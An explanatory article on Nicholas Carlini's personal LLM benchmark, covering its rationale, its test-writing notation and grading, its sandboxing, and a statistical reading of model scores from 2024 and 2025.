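# Nicholas Carlini's "Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark": its rationale, design and results

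## What Carlini built in February 2024 and why

Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark is a set of nearly 100 automated tests for large language models (LLMs). The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini released it on 19 February 2024. He drew the tasks from his own conversations with language models. *My benchmark for large language models* (Carlini, 2024), the post that accompanied the release, lists examples such as rewriting a Python function as a faster one in C, turning English sentences into database queries, and working out what a piece of unreadable JavaScript does. When a program could not check the answer to his original request because it depended too much on context, he reduced the request to a question that a program could check. He also wrote a small programming notation so that other people could add tests.

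Carlini's research is mostly about attacking machine-learning systems, such as by corrupting their training data or extracting text they have memorised. He joined Google Brain in 2018, after a doctorate at Berkeley. Brain later merged into Google DeepMind, where he was working when the benchmark came out. He called the benchmark a personal project with no connection to his employer. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced a move to Anthropic, at first for a year, and he was still there when Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) appeared in April 2026.

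### Homework and real requests

In early 2024, researchers relied on a handful of tests. Ruder named three in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*: MMLU for general language understanding, GSM8K for mathematical reasoning and HumanEval for code. MMLU, the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Some of the questions are flawed or wrong, as Wolfe recounts in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*.

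Carlini complained that such tests resemble homework. He mostly asked models to do three other things: write the skeleton of a new program from a description, change existing code (to run faster, say, or to work in another language), and answer questions that are hard to search for because they have no good keywords. One test uses a question of this last kind exactly as he typed it. In Python, a programmer defines what an operator such as + does to a new type of object by writing a method with a special name, here `__add__`. Carlini wanted the matching name for the operator ~, and asked which `__thing__` to use, "kind of like how `__add__` is for +". A colleague would understand this at once, but it gave a search engine of the time few useful terms to match.

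The tests reflect Carlini's own projects and interests. One requires a C program that draws an American flag, because he was preparing an entry for a contest in deliberately obscure C code and needed a minimal image generator. Several involve an assembly language (a notation close to a processor's instructions) that he had invented for a computer he was building inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Others involve fixing machine-learning research code. A few are for fun, such as turning film titles into emoji.

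Carlini grants that it matters if a model may be excellent at things he never asks for, but he leaves measuring that to academic benchmarks. He is blunter in the README, the explanatory file that comes with the code. Ecosyste.ms' *Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark* includes a copy from May 2024, in which he says that this is not a serious academic benchmark and warns readers not to use it to decide which model is more capable, more factual or less harmful. He writes that researchers probably should not cite it, and that those who do should record the exact version of the code because he edits tests without warning.

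Carlini wanted help deciding whether to switch to a new model. In an August 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, he said that models kept arriving with record scores on some benchmark, but he still did not know whether to use them. He did not think the benchmarks were bad, because for years the models had no practical use and researchers could track progress on any hard task that tended to improve as models improved. His example was image recognition, where a great deal of progress came from telling apart hundreds of dog breeds, which nobody needed to do. Once people want to use the models, they need tests that track usefulness, and Carlini expected each person to find different things useful.

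The quick alternative is to try a new model a few times and form an impression. Ruder noted in 2024 that researchers and practitioners increasingly relied on intuition in this way. Carlini objected in the interview that five toy questions yield very little information, and that a program can just as easily run 100.

The arithmetic supports Carlini. A model that can do half of what a user asks of it has a nearly one in five chance (6 in 32) of getting at least four out of five questions right, which would leave the user far too impressed. Its chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 right is below one in a billion, provided the questions are independent. Carlini's are not quite independent, since several share an invented assembly language, so the real gain from asking more questions is somewhat smaller. Even 100 independent questions leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points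 either way, which is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but too large to separate two models of similar ability.

In July, Willison (2024) posted a passage that favoured "vibemarking", or judging models by the subjective experience of using them, on sites such as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site compare the answers of two models and vote. Pooling many people's votes avoids relying on one person's tiny sample, but a programmer who wants help with research code has no particular reason to trust votes based on other people's requests.

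### Typing the question and getting the answer

Carlini also refused to do prompt engineering, which means rewording a request to get a better answer from a model. In the release post he mocks telling a model that it is an expert, promising it a $100,000 tip and threatening to kill a kitten, and adds that people had seriously proposed each of these within the past year. For example, the blogger minimaxir (2024) got consistent behaviour out of a chatbot by offering it money, after the same instructions without the tip had given an unsatisfying answer. A year earlier, the blogger had made another chatbot follow a long list of rules by adding a death threat. Readers on the forum Hacker News argued about the tipping demonstration, and one doubted that anybody could quantify the effect.

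Carlini doesn't refine his prompts, mostly because of the time it takes. In the Latent Space interview, he said that when he told people who build models that a model had not been useful, they usually replied that he was using it wrong. This reminded him of iPhone owners being told they were "holding it wrong", and he planned to keep using models the same way. If finding the right phrasing takes him longer than writing the program himself, the model has saved him no time, and after many years of programming he can often just write it. He allowed that someone who has never programmed might happily write five paragraphs of careful English to get a working program.

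There is a good case for instead measuring the best performance anybody can get out of a model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved about 33% of the tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of real software bugs, with a simple set-up. The best public set-up known to use the model reached 62.2%. Such set-ups typically have special prompts for isolating the bug and writing tests, and they let the model retry. The higher figure is more useful for forecasting what models will do in the world, but it makes models harder to compare because nearly every record comes from a different set-up.

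Carlini told his interviewers that he was "entirely fine" with elaborate prompting when the aim is to find a model's true capability. He said this was useful to know because a user who knows the best a model can do can decide whether a better question is worth the effort. But he wanted scores without such prompting to be available as well. One of the hosts pointed out that developers sometimes reported MMLU scores with as many as 50 worked examples in the prompt, which no ordinary user supplies.

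The gap between the two numbers can also shrink without any effort from the user. Carlini recalled that two years before the interview, he would have had to tell a model to think step by step about an integral. By August 2024, many models did so without being told. Once a developer trains such a trick into the model or adds it to the surrounding software, even a lazy user benefits, and the improvement shows up in a test made of plain questions.

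### What a pass or a failure shows

Because the questions are unpolished, a model may fail one that was ambiguous or badly worded. Carlini acknowledges this in the README on Ecosyste.ms, under the heading "Failing a question doesn't mean much". He argues that a pass means more, because the Rust compiler, for example, rejects so many kinds of mistake that no model gets a program to compile by luck. But a model can easily fail by bad luck if it writes a correct function and gives it a name the test doesn't expect, so the test never calls it.

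Later experiments support Carlini on single failures. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, 100 times in each of two wordings: a polite one ("Please answer") and a command ("I order you to answer"). One wording scored 61 percentage points higher than the other on one question and 63 points lower on another. Over the whole set, the two scored almost the same. So one failure on a clumsily worded question is weak evidence, much weaker than a total over many questions.

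But some effects of wording don't cancel out. When the researchers dropped an instruction on how to format the answer, GPT-4o got noticeably fewer questions right on all 100 attempts. A pattern in the wording of a whole set of questions can lower the overall score, and Carlini's questions deliberately share such a pattern.

Sometimes the scoring is at fault. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in twelve wordings and scored the answers in two ways. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under a mechanical scoring rule ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the rigid scoring rule, not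 the model. Many of Carlini's tests run the model's code and inspect the result, which is more reliable than matching words, but the misnamed function is the same kind of scoring failure.

Two tests from the set show how far the asymmetry holds. In one, Carlini asks how to fix a line of code that uses a tool called AutoModel, so that it loads a model "with lm head". He expects the answer `AutoModelForCausalLM`. A class called `AutoModelWithLMHead` also exists and matches his wording better, but a model that suggests it fails. Carlini maintains that the test is not broken, because this was not what he was looking for. The failure is almost no evidence that the model does not know the library, but it is fairly good evidence about how useful the model is to Carlini, since he typed what he would normally type and did not get what he needed. His own heading understates the significance of such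 failures. In the other test, the misnamed function does mean little, since a person reading the answer would see the function and call it.

The question about the operator `~` casts doubt on the other half of the claim. The test passes any answer that contains either `__inv__` or `__invert__`. Python calls `__invert__`, so using `~` on an object that defines only `__inv__` raises an error. A wrong answer can therefore pass, and so can an answer that lists every special method name in Python. A pass is strong evidence when a program had to run and produce the right output, but much weaker evidence when the answer only had to contain a certain word.

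### Memorised answers

Carlini writes in the release post that he does not care whether a model gets an answer right by reasoning or by having memorised it because somebody else once asked the same thing. Yet in the Latent Space interview he recommended personal benchmarks partly because nobody trains for them. A developer who wants a high score on a famous benchmark can collect and train on data that resemble its questions, while a user can be fairly confident that no one has done this for an obscure benchmark. It is not obvious why this should be an advantage if only the right answer counts.

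A user runs old requests on a new model to guess how it will handle the next ones. When the model answers from memory, whether the pass helps with that guess depends on how the model came to memorize the answer. If it knows the answer because the subject comes up all over the web, it probably knows the answers to many similar questions, and the pass is a fair sign of how it will do on them. One of Carlini's tests asks only for recall of a fact, the "hidden dimension" of Llama 2 70B, which is a number that describes the internal size of a model from Meta.

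Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. Another of the tests shows a model some data in uuencode, an old way of writing files as text, and asks what the format is. Carlini had come across such data in a file from the 1990s, and none of the models he tried in February 2024 recognised it. A later model that had trained on the published test could name the format of that one example but fail on the next old file, so its pass would mislead even a user who cares only about right answers.

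The published tests could also mislead a user who is deciding whether to switch to a newer model. Models that finished training before February 2024 cannot have seen the tests, but later ones may have, so some of a new model's lead over an old one could come from that exposure.

Outsiders have trouble telling how often this happens. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 models and found that the developers of only nine had published enough for others to judge the overlap between training and test data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) approached the question indirectly by paraphrasing existing benchmark questions. Most models did worse on the new wording, as they would if they had partly memorised the original. The drop looked smaller on newer benchmarks, but that trend was not statistically significant.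 The rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues describe could also account for some of the drop.

Carlini knows the problem from his own research, in which he and his colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat passages of at least 50 words verbatim from the web. In the interview, he mentioned one way to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark file. The order of the questions is arbitrary, so if it makes a difference to the model, the model has probably trained on the file.

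Carlini lost part of the protection he was recommending when he published his tests, as his interviewers noticed. He had also put the models' outputs online, so any company that collects web pages could get correct answers to many of the questions. He replied that he had never hoped people would adopt his benchmark and that they should write their own. He reckoned that if even 0.1% of users did, there would be hundreds of new benchmarks, and he could look up the results of people whose work resembled his. Sharing results would bring back some of the exposure, since others can consult only what a benchmark's owner has made public. Owners could share results without the questions, but readers would then have to trust that the questions resembled their own.

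## How a test is written, run and graded

The notation in which Carlini writes his tests is a domain-specific language (DSL), meaning one built for a single job. The simplest test in Carlini's release post fits on one line:

```
"Write hello world in python" >> LLMRun() >> PythonRun() >> SubstringEvaluator("hello world")
```

The `>>` operator means "and then do". The text on the left is the question. `LLMRun()` sends it to the model being tested, `PythonRun()` runs the program the model returns, and `SubstringEvaluator` checks whether the program's output contains "hello world". Each of these steps is a node, which takes the previous step's output and passes on its own. The node that determines whether the output passes is called the evaluator.

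In the slightly longer version in the test file, Carlini asks for a program that prints the exact string "hello world", plus a sentence on how it works. Python would fail on the English sentence, so an extra node, `ExtractCode`, first separates the code from the explanation. Normally it takes the first marked block of code in the answer. When Adkins (2024), in *Practical Benchmarking for LLMs*, ran the test on an answer with no marked block, the framework prompted a language model to return only the code, with an instruction in capitals not to change it.

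Naming the exact string also matters. Programmers traditionally print "Hello, World!", and the comma alone would fail the one-line version.

### How Python reads the arrows

In ordinary Python, `>>` shifts the binary digits of a number to the right, so `12 >> 2` gives 3. A programmer can redefine it for a new type of object, just as they can redefine `+` with `__add__`. When Python evaluates `a >> b`, it first looks for a method named `__rshift__` on `a`. If `a` has none, Python tries `__rrshift__` on `b`.

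Carlini's notation needs `__rshift__` to join one node to the next and `__rrshift__` to start the chain. The chain begins with a plain string, which has no `__rshift__`, so Python calls the first node's `__rrshift__`, which accepts the string as the opening step.

Joining two nodes produces a larger node that holds both, and nothing runs until the test starts. The larger node then runs its first part and passes the output to its second, as an error trace in Adkins' notebook shows. A larger node can also be joined to more nodes, so a chain can have any length.

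Two more operators combine checks. A test passes with `|` if either evaluator is satisfied, and with `&` only if both are. Carlini uses `&` in a test where the model writes a program that builds an image file byte by byte. A second model then describes the picture, and its description must contain both "triangle" and "red". `&` can also join whole branches of a test. In one example, Carlini asks for a single file that prints "hello world" both as a Python program and as a C program, and runs it each way.

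In one test, the model must build a miniature version of the `>>` notation that chains a number through steps such as squaring and adding one. The evaluator then checks for "625" in the output of a new chain. In Carlini's log of one run, the program prints 625 and then crashes because the test adds a comparison with a placeholder value of 0. It still passes because the evaluator finds "625" and ignores the error message that follows. The test itself caused this crash, so the pass is deserved, but a program that printed 625 and then hit a real bug would also pass.

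### The flag test in full

Carlini's flag test asks for a C program that sends an American flag, as a .bmp image, to standard output, the channel on which programs normally print text. BMP is a simple format in which a short header gives the picture's dimensions and the colour values of the pixels follow. The test then goes through these steps:

1. `ExtractCode` isolates the program from the rest of the answer.
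2. `CRun` compiles and runs it, and keeps the output as raw bytes.
3. `LLMVisionRun` shows those bytes, as a picture, to a second model that can interpret images, and asks "What flag is shown in this image?"
4. Three `SubstringEvaluator` nodes, joined by `|`, look for "United States", "USA" and "America" in the reply, and any one of them is enough.

Two failures in Carlini's logs look fair. One program fills 200 rows of pixels but sets the height to 40 in the header, and the vision model replied that the image was too small to identify. The other program draws solid blocks, with no stars or stripes, and gets the colours wrong because BMP stores each pixel's blue value before its red one. The vision model identified the flag of Haiti on the left and the flag of France on the right. The Haiti answer was reasonable, because the left side of the picture was blue over red, like Haiti's flag.

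However, a correct program can still fail at several points. If the model splits its program across two blocks of code, extracting only the first misses the rest. The vision model may decline to answer or misread a good picture. It may also recognise the flag but call it "the Stars and Stripes" or "the U.S. flag", neither of which matches. The version in the release post lists only "United States" and "USA", so it would reject even "the American flag".

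Another program logged in Carlini's results writes the image header to a file named `flag.bmp`. Even a perfect flag saved that way would fail, because the vision model receives only what the program writes to standard output. This failure is harder to blame on the test, since the prompt specifies where the image should go.

A wrong program can pass because the check matches words and ignores what the sentence means. For example, it would accept a reply that the picture "is not the flag of the United States". A crude flag with too few stripes may also pass if the vision model recognises it. The missing stripes matter less to Carlini, who wanted a minimal image generator to build on and could add them himself.

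The same file contains an easier version with the Italian flag, which is three vertical bands. A model that passes this version but fails the American one probably got the file format right and the drawing wrong. The easier version still catches the colour mistake, because swapping red and blue turns Italy's green, white and red into green, white and blue.

### Tests with several turns

Some tasks take more than one exchange. Carlini's simplest example uses Git, a program that records versions of a project. Each recorded version is a commit, and the project with its history is a repository. A `Setup` node creates two files, `a` and `b`, and the prompt asks the model to make a repository and commit both, giving one command at a time.

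The `UntilDone` node then repeatedly extracts the command from the model's reply, runs it in a terminal, and sends the output back with a request for the next command. The loop stops when the repository contains exactly one commit, or after four rounds. The same check for exactly one commit then determines the grade. Three commands are enough (create the repository, add the files, commit them), so the model has one round to spare.

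The check counts commits without looking inside them. A model that commits only `a`, or records an empty commit, passes.

A harder test gives the model six rounds. Carlini tells the model he has forgotten the name of a second branch (a parallel line of work) and asks it to copy the first commit there that differs from the main branch onto the main branch. The second branch has two such commits, an older one that adds file `c` and a newer one that adds file `d`. In one log from April 2025, a model found the branch, used Git to find the oldest differing commit and copied it, in three commands. In several logged runs from May 2024, the model listed the commits and copied the top one, which was `d` because Git lists the newest commit first, then ran out of rounds without correcting the mistake.

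In the Latent Space interview, Carlini said the final check examines the commit history. The published code checks only that files `c` and `e` exist with the right contents and that `d` does not exist. File `e` was on the main branch from the start, so a model could pass by creating `c` with the right contents, without committing anything.

One of the interviewers objected that developers train these models for conversation, while Carlini's tests, like most others, mostly ask one question and grade one answer. Carlini's published examples of his own model use ran to perhaps 20 turns. He agreed and said he wanted many more multi-turn tests, but had far fewer than his real use would call for because they are harder to grade. In the latest results grid, only five of about 140 entries carry the tag "agent", which marks the multi-turn Git and database tests, and two others are games of Twenty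 Questions.

Conversations are hard to test automatically, partly because a user's next message depends on what the model has just said, so the test needs something to stand in for the user. For Git commands, a terminal can fill this role because its output is exactly what a user would paste back. In the failed runs, the model copied the wrong commit. A person watching would probably have told it so, but the terminal output showed only that the copying had worked. Many conversations also leave nothing as definite as a repository to inspect.

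### Running code that nobody has read

The tests run programs that no person has checked. Some ask the model to move or rename files, and a bug in such a program could easily damage the user's files. Carlini writes in the README on Ecosyste.ms that he does not expect models to wipe a disk out of malice, but thinks buggy code is likely to "accidentally trash your computer". The framework therefore runs the code in a container, an isolated environment that it deletes after the test.

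The container also gives every model the same conditions. Some tests assume a fresh copy of the Ubuntu operating system with particular software installed, and may behave differently elsewhere. A few also need the Chrome browser to check whether the model's web page works.

Users can choose either Docker or Podman as the container program. Carlini prefers Podman because Docker on Linux requires administrator rights or something close to them, which he says "scares me a bit". He had studied the security of such systems professionally, but he told Latent Space that he had never used Docker before January 2024. He had a language model teach him just enough to run the benchmark's code safely.

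To run the models' code directly on their own machine instead of in a container, users must switch on an option with a long name in capitals. In the README on Ecosyste.ms, the name is a statement that the user trusts language models blindly and accepts that they may wreck the machine or set it on fire. The joke has a purpose, because users can't switch off the protection without typing out what might happen. Adkins tells readers to set the option if they use neither Docker nor Podman. This is less risky on Google Colab, where the notebook ran, because Colab lends users a temporary machine, but it would be a bad idea on a laptop full of personal files.

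### When a model does the grading

The flag test depends on a model judge, a second language model that helps decide whether an answer is right. Other tests use a judge to read written explanations. Carlini defends this approach in the README on Ecosyste.ms by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. The flag test illustrates this, since naming a familiar flag takes much less skill than writing a program that produces a valid image of it.

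He also kept the judge's questions as simple as he could. GPT-4 Turbo worked well as the judge. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost identical results, although GPT-4 Turbo was more reliable in a few cases. Their agreement suggests that most of the questions are easy to judge, but it would not reveal mistakes that both models make.

Carlini told Latent Space that the alternative was not to test such answers at all, and that he was content as long as the judge did better than roughly random. That standard is too low for a set of this size. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict with probability *a*, whether the answer is good or bad. A model that truly answers a share *p* of the questions correctly will then receive a measured pass rate of

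*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*).

If two models truly get 70% and 50% of questions right, a judge that is right 95% of the time would score them at 68% and 50%, which preserves most of the gap. A judge that is right 60% of the time would score them at 54% and 50%, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 questions. Carlini's stronger argument is that he had inspected the verdicts and found them almost always correct when he asked the judge in the right way. He gave no count, so how much error remains is unknown.

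One of the tests for fun asks a model to convert film titles into emoji. Carlini grades it by having the same model turn the emoji back into titles, so a model could pass with emoji that it can decode but nobody else would understand.

### Rules for new tests

Carlini invited contributions and set five rules for them in the README on Ecosyste.ms:

- A program must be able to check the answer.
- The test should finish quickly, because he doesn't want to wait minutes for it.
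- The author should not try the test on models while writing it.
- A pass should demonstrate an interesting ability, so trick questions that exist only to make models fail are out.
- The test must not download large amounts of data, since somebody has to pay for that on every run.

Contributors may not try out their tests on models. Models choose their words partly at random, and Carlini argues that enough trial and error can get almost any behaviour out of them. Someone who keeps rewording a question until a favourite model passes has written a test that favours that model. The rule also keeps contributed questions as unpolished as Carlini's own.

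In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, the programmer ezyang (2025) adds a task only if a leading model has already failed it, which Carlini's rule forbids. This keeps the set difficult, but it puts the model that failed at a disadvantage against its rivals. However, ezyang then looks for a model or wording that passes, which helps expose mistakes in the test.

The description of the red-triangle test specifies a JPEG image, but its prompt specifies a GIF, and every model in Carlini's latest grid fails it. Carlini could check whether the failures come from the models or the test by running a correct, hand-written program through it, without tuning the question to any model.

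The rules exclude many of the things people do with language models. Carlini says much of his own use is impossible to check mechanically, especially when he pastes in a large block of code and asks for a specific change. The programmer ezyang has the same difficulty, because most of ezyang's requests concern existing projects and don't suit tests that require one prompt to produce one self-contained program. A request to make an explanation clearer has no output that a program could match. Training a machine-learning model on a large dataset has a measurable result, but the rules on speed and downloads would exclude it.

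### Which version produced a score

Carlini accepts corrections only to tests that are objectively wrong, such as one that calls 6 a prime number, and not to ambiguous ones like the AutoModel question. By May 2024, the README on Ecosyste.ms mentioned three occasions when he had edited tests without warning.

Small edits to a test can change a model's score. For example, adding "America" to the accepted words in the flag test turns the reply "the American flag" from a failure into a pass. Carlini therefore asks anyone who cites a result to give the commit hash, a string of letters and digits that Git computes from the contents and history of a version. Every committed change produces a new hash, so a reader can use it to retrieve the exact tests behind a score.

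The framework also stores its results under the hash and can rerun only the tests that have changed since an earlier version, which saves money because a full run costs a few dollars per model. Results can still differ under the same hash, because users can choose their own judge and the companies that host the models can update them. A careful citation would therefore also name the judge and give the date of the run.

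## How models scored from 2024 to 2025

Two sets of Carlini's own scores are available: a short list in the README that Ecosyste.ms copied in mid-May 2024, and a grid on Carlini's website with a row for each test and a column for each model. The grid is undated, but it includes an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whose name ends in 03-25, for 25 March, so Carlini must have produced it in late March 2025 or later.

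| Model | README, May 2024 | Grid, spring 2025 | Runs of each test in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | – | 71% | 1 |
| o3-mini | – | 70% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | – | 69% | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 67% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 44% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33% | – | – |
| Mistral Large | 29% | – | – |
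| GPT-3.5 | 27% | – | – |
| Mistral Medium | 24% | – | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 18% | – | – |

The February 2024 release post had a table of results, but its figures have not been found. SourcePulse, a site that summarises software projects, mentions a later README with results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gives no numbers. No results grid that includes a newer model has been found either.

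The best score rose by 22 percentage points in about a year. The top three models in the grid are all reasoning models, trained to write out their working at length before they answer. This training helped on several of the tests that Carlini discussed in February 2024, but on a few the newer models did worse than the older ones.

### Four tests from the February post

In the release post, Carlini was surprised that several models could explain a compressed piece of JavaScript that computes the first 20 prime numbers. By the time of the grid, this was routine. The grid has two tests of this kind, and the only failures are two of Claude 3.5 Haiku's five runs on the harder one. Carlini also picked out four kinds of task that most or all models failed in February 2024. The grid has nine rows for them:

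| Test | DeepSeek | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify uuencoded text | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Decode uuencoded text | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Write a program in a new assembly language | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| The same, another version | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
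| Write an interpreter for it from a description | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/1 | 2/2 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Write an interpreter for it from an example | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 1/2 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Add a person to a live database | 0/1 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Evaluate a C expression | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| The same, another version | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 2/2 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

To decode uuencoded text, a reader subtracts 32 from each character's numerical code and writes the result as six binary digits. Every four characters give 24 digits, which make three ordinary characters. Carlini's string starts with `H`, which gives the length, and continues with `,3DR`. Those four characters stand for 12, 19, 36 and 50, and decode to "192". Another 13 groups follow, and the whole string decodes to six five-digit numbers. The decoding test checks the answer for three of those numbers.

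GPT-4o recognised the uuencoding every time but never decoded it. The three reasoning models did both. This would be expected if writing out intermediate steps helps, because decoding takes many easy steps and a model that answers at once has nowhere to carry them out. Models that can't do the steps tend to make up an answer. In one of Carlini's logs, a model recognises the format and then reports that the text decodes to "Hello World!"

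Another log, apparently from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shows two failed attempts at the identification test, in which the model guesses Base64, a far more common encoding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional reasoning mode, but the grid doesn't show whether Carlini switched it on.

Carlini also changed how he graded the identification test. In one log, the model named the format correctly in all five runs but passed only two, because the check looked for lowercase "uuencode" and rejected "UUencode". The published version ignores case and would pass all five answers. Some of the change since early 2024 could therefore come from the grading. But in another log of five failed runs, the model did not recognize the format and suggested a custom encoding or corrupted data.

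#### A language no model has seen

The assembly tests use the language Carlini invented, so a model cannot know it from training. In February 2024, he found that models very rarely succeeded at writing programs in it or writing an interpreter for it (a program that reads and carries out its instructions). He thought the task was just becoming possible.

In the grid, five of the six models passed one of the two program-writing tests at least once, and none ever passed the other. Most models had some success at writing an interpreter from a description. Writing one from an example is harder. The model sees only a program that finds prime numbers and has to infer the rules, such as that `EQ` compares two values and `JF` jumps to another part of the program if they differ. Only DeepSeek's single run and one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two runs passed this test.

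This test has changed too. In a logged prompt, the sample program compares a register (a small storage slot in the processor) directly with the number 1. In the published code, it first puts the 1 in a second register and then compares the two registers, so an interpreter has one fewer form of the compare instruction to handle.

#### A live database

For the database test, Carlini connects the model to a table of ten people and asks it to add an eleventh, Victor, who should be as old as the youngest person and have the most common profession. Carlini doesn't give the model the column names, which are slightly odd (`a_name`, `person_age`, `the_profession`), and allows it ten rounds to inspect the database and make the change. The youngest person is 25 and the only profession that occurs twice is doctor, so the test checks for a 25-year-old doctor called Victor.

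In February 2024, most models could not work out how to proceed, but GPT-4 did fairly well. In one log, GPT-4 looks up the most common profession, gets "Doctor" back, and adds Victor correctly.

A year later, the two weakest models in the grid passed all ten of their combined runs, while DeepSeek failed its only run and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed both of its runs. DeepSeek and Claude can probably write such simple database queries, and the cause may instead be how the test's code reads their commands. It sends the database only the text between the first two backticks in a model's command. If a model marks its command with three backticks, the usual way to set off a block of code, there is nothing between the first two, and the database receives an empty line. The grid alone doesn't show whether this happened to DeepSeek and Claude. If it did, their failures are almost no evidence about their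 knowledge of databases.

#### The C expression

Carlini called the question of what `-~++*x--` does in C one of his favourite tests. Here `x` is a pointer, meaning a variable that holds the location of a number in memory. Call that number *n*. C applies the operators in this order:

1. `x--` supplies the location that `x` holds now, and moves the pointer back one place afterwards.
2. `*` fetches the number at the original location, which is *n*.
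3. `++` adds one to that number, giving *n* + 1.
4. `~` flips every binary digit. Because of the way computers store negative numbers, flipping the digits of *k* gives −*k* − 1. The result here is −(*n* + 1) − 1, or −*n* − 2.
5. `-` changes the sign, giving *n* + 2.

If *n* is 5, the successive values are 5, 6, −7 and 7, so the expected answer is `*x+2`. The expression also changes the stored number and moves the pointer, but the model is told to ignore such side effects.

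Very few models got this question right in February 2024. In one log, Gemini Pro reads the `*` as multiplication and gets −20. Carlini wrote two versions of the question, one of which includes a prompt to think out loud first. Few tests in the grid separated stronger from weaker models as clearly. Across both versions, the four stronger models passed 11 of their 12 runs, while the two weaker ones passed one of 20.

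The logs of this test also contain judging errors. An early version relied entirely on a model to judge whether the final answer was `*x+2`. In three logged runs of a later version, including one by DeepSeek, the answer was exactly that, but the judge model's output was "The student fails." The runs passed only because Carlini had added a second check that searches the text for `*x + 2`. Three cases don't establish an error rate, but they show that a judge could get even a very simple comparison wrong. Any similar mistakes under the early version would have counted against the model being tested.

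### How much the percentages can bear

The grid has 140 rows. Every model passed 24 of them on every run, including "hello world", a square-root function and the question about Python's `~` operator. Every model failed another 13 on every run, including a question about an obscure browser error and two that ask the model to find mathematical mistakes in a paper. These 37 rows don't distinguish the six models. The scores also don't show whether the 13 failed rows are hard or broken.

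The percentages match the average share of runs passed, rounded down to a whole number. DeepSeek passed 100 of 140 tests, or 71.4%. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 198 of 280 runs, or 70.7%, which the grid shows as 70%. The table shows a one-point gap between them, but the actual gap is 0.7 points, or one test.

DeepSeek passed 100 tests and Gemini passed 97. DeepSeek passed 20 tests that Gemini failed, and Gemini passed 17 that DeepSeek failed. If the models were equally good, each of these 37 tests would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 17 would occur about three times out of four. The lead is therefore little evidence that DeepSeek is better, even at Carlini's kind of question.

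Carlini ran DeepSeek and Gemini only once on each test, but results can change from one run to the next. Over five runs, GPT-4o passed 45 tests every time, failed 50 every time, and had mixed results on the other 45. For the tests with mixed results, a single run would have recorded a pass or a failure by chance.

The variance of the total score gives an estimate of how far this luck moves it. A test that a model passes with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to that variance. With GPT-4o's observed pass rates, these terms sum to 8.4 over the grid. Five runs per test slightly understate the variation, and the standard correction (multiplying by 5/4) raises the sum to 10.5, for a standard deviation of about 3.2 tests. A single run of GPT-4o would thus typically score about three tests, or a little over two percentage points, above or below its average, and about one run in twenty would differ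 from that average by more than six tests.

The newer models' results seem to vary between runs about as much as GPT-4o's. In two runs of each test, o3-mini passed once and failed once on 14 tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 27. With GPT-4o's level of variation, the expected number of such tests would be 21. If DeepSeek's and Gemini's results vary about as much, running both models again could easily reverse their order.

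The same figure implies that two runs of GPT-4o would disagree on about 21 tests, so more than half of the 37 disagreements between DeepSeek and Gemini could be ordinary variation between runs of a single model. The rest probably reflect real differences in ability. A user choosing between the two would learn more from the tests on which they differ than from their total scores, but only after several more runs.

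Some tasks also count more than once, so a model that is good at one of them gains several points for it. The 140 rows have only 113 different descriptions, and 48 rows share a description with at least one other. This is because a single test file often holds two versions of a task, such as an ordinary one and an easier one, as Adkins shows in a log from March 2024.

The extreme case is a request to shorten repetitive C code, which has six rows. DeepSeek passed four of them and Gemini passed one, which accounts for DeepSeek's entire lead. Each model passed 96 of the other 134 rows.

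The larger gaps are much more reliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the top four, passed the equivalent of 27 more tests than GPT-4o, several times the gap expected from chance variation between runs. The grid is good evidence that the top four models were more useful for Carlini's questions than the bottom two, but it isn't enough to rank the top four. Similar caution applies to the scores in the May 2024 README, which doesn't give the number of runs. Mistral Large's two-point lead over GPT-3.5 means very little, but GPT-4o's 31-point lead over Gemini Pro 1.0 is hard to attribute to chance.

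### Comparing May 2024 with spring 2025

Only GPT-4o appears in both snapshots. It scored 49% in the first and 48% in the second, a difference smaller than the variation between single runs. If Carlini had made the test set much harder or easier between snapshots, GPT-4o's score should have changed more. This gives some confidence that most of the rise from the 2024 scores to the newer models' scores of around 70% is real.

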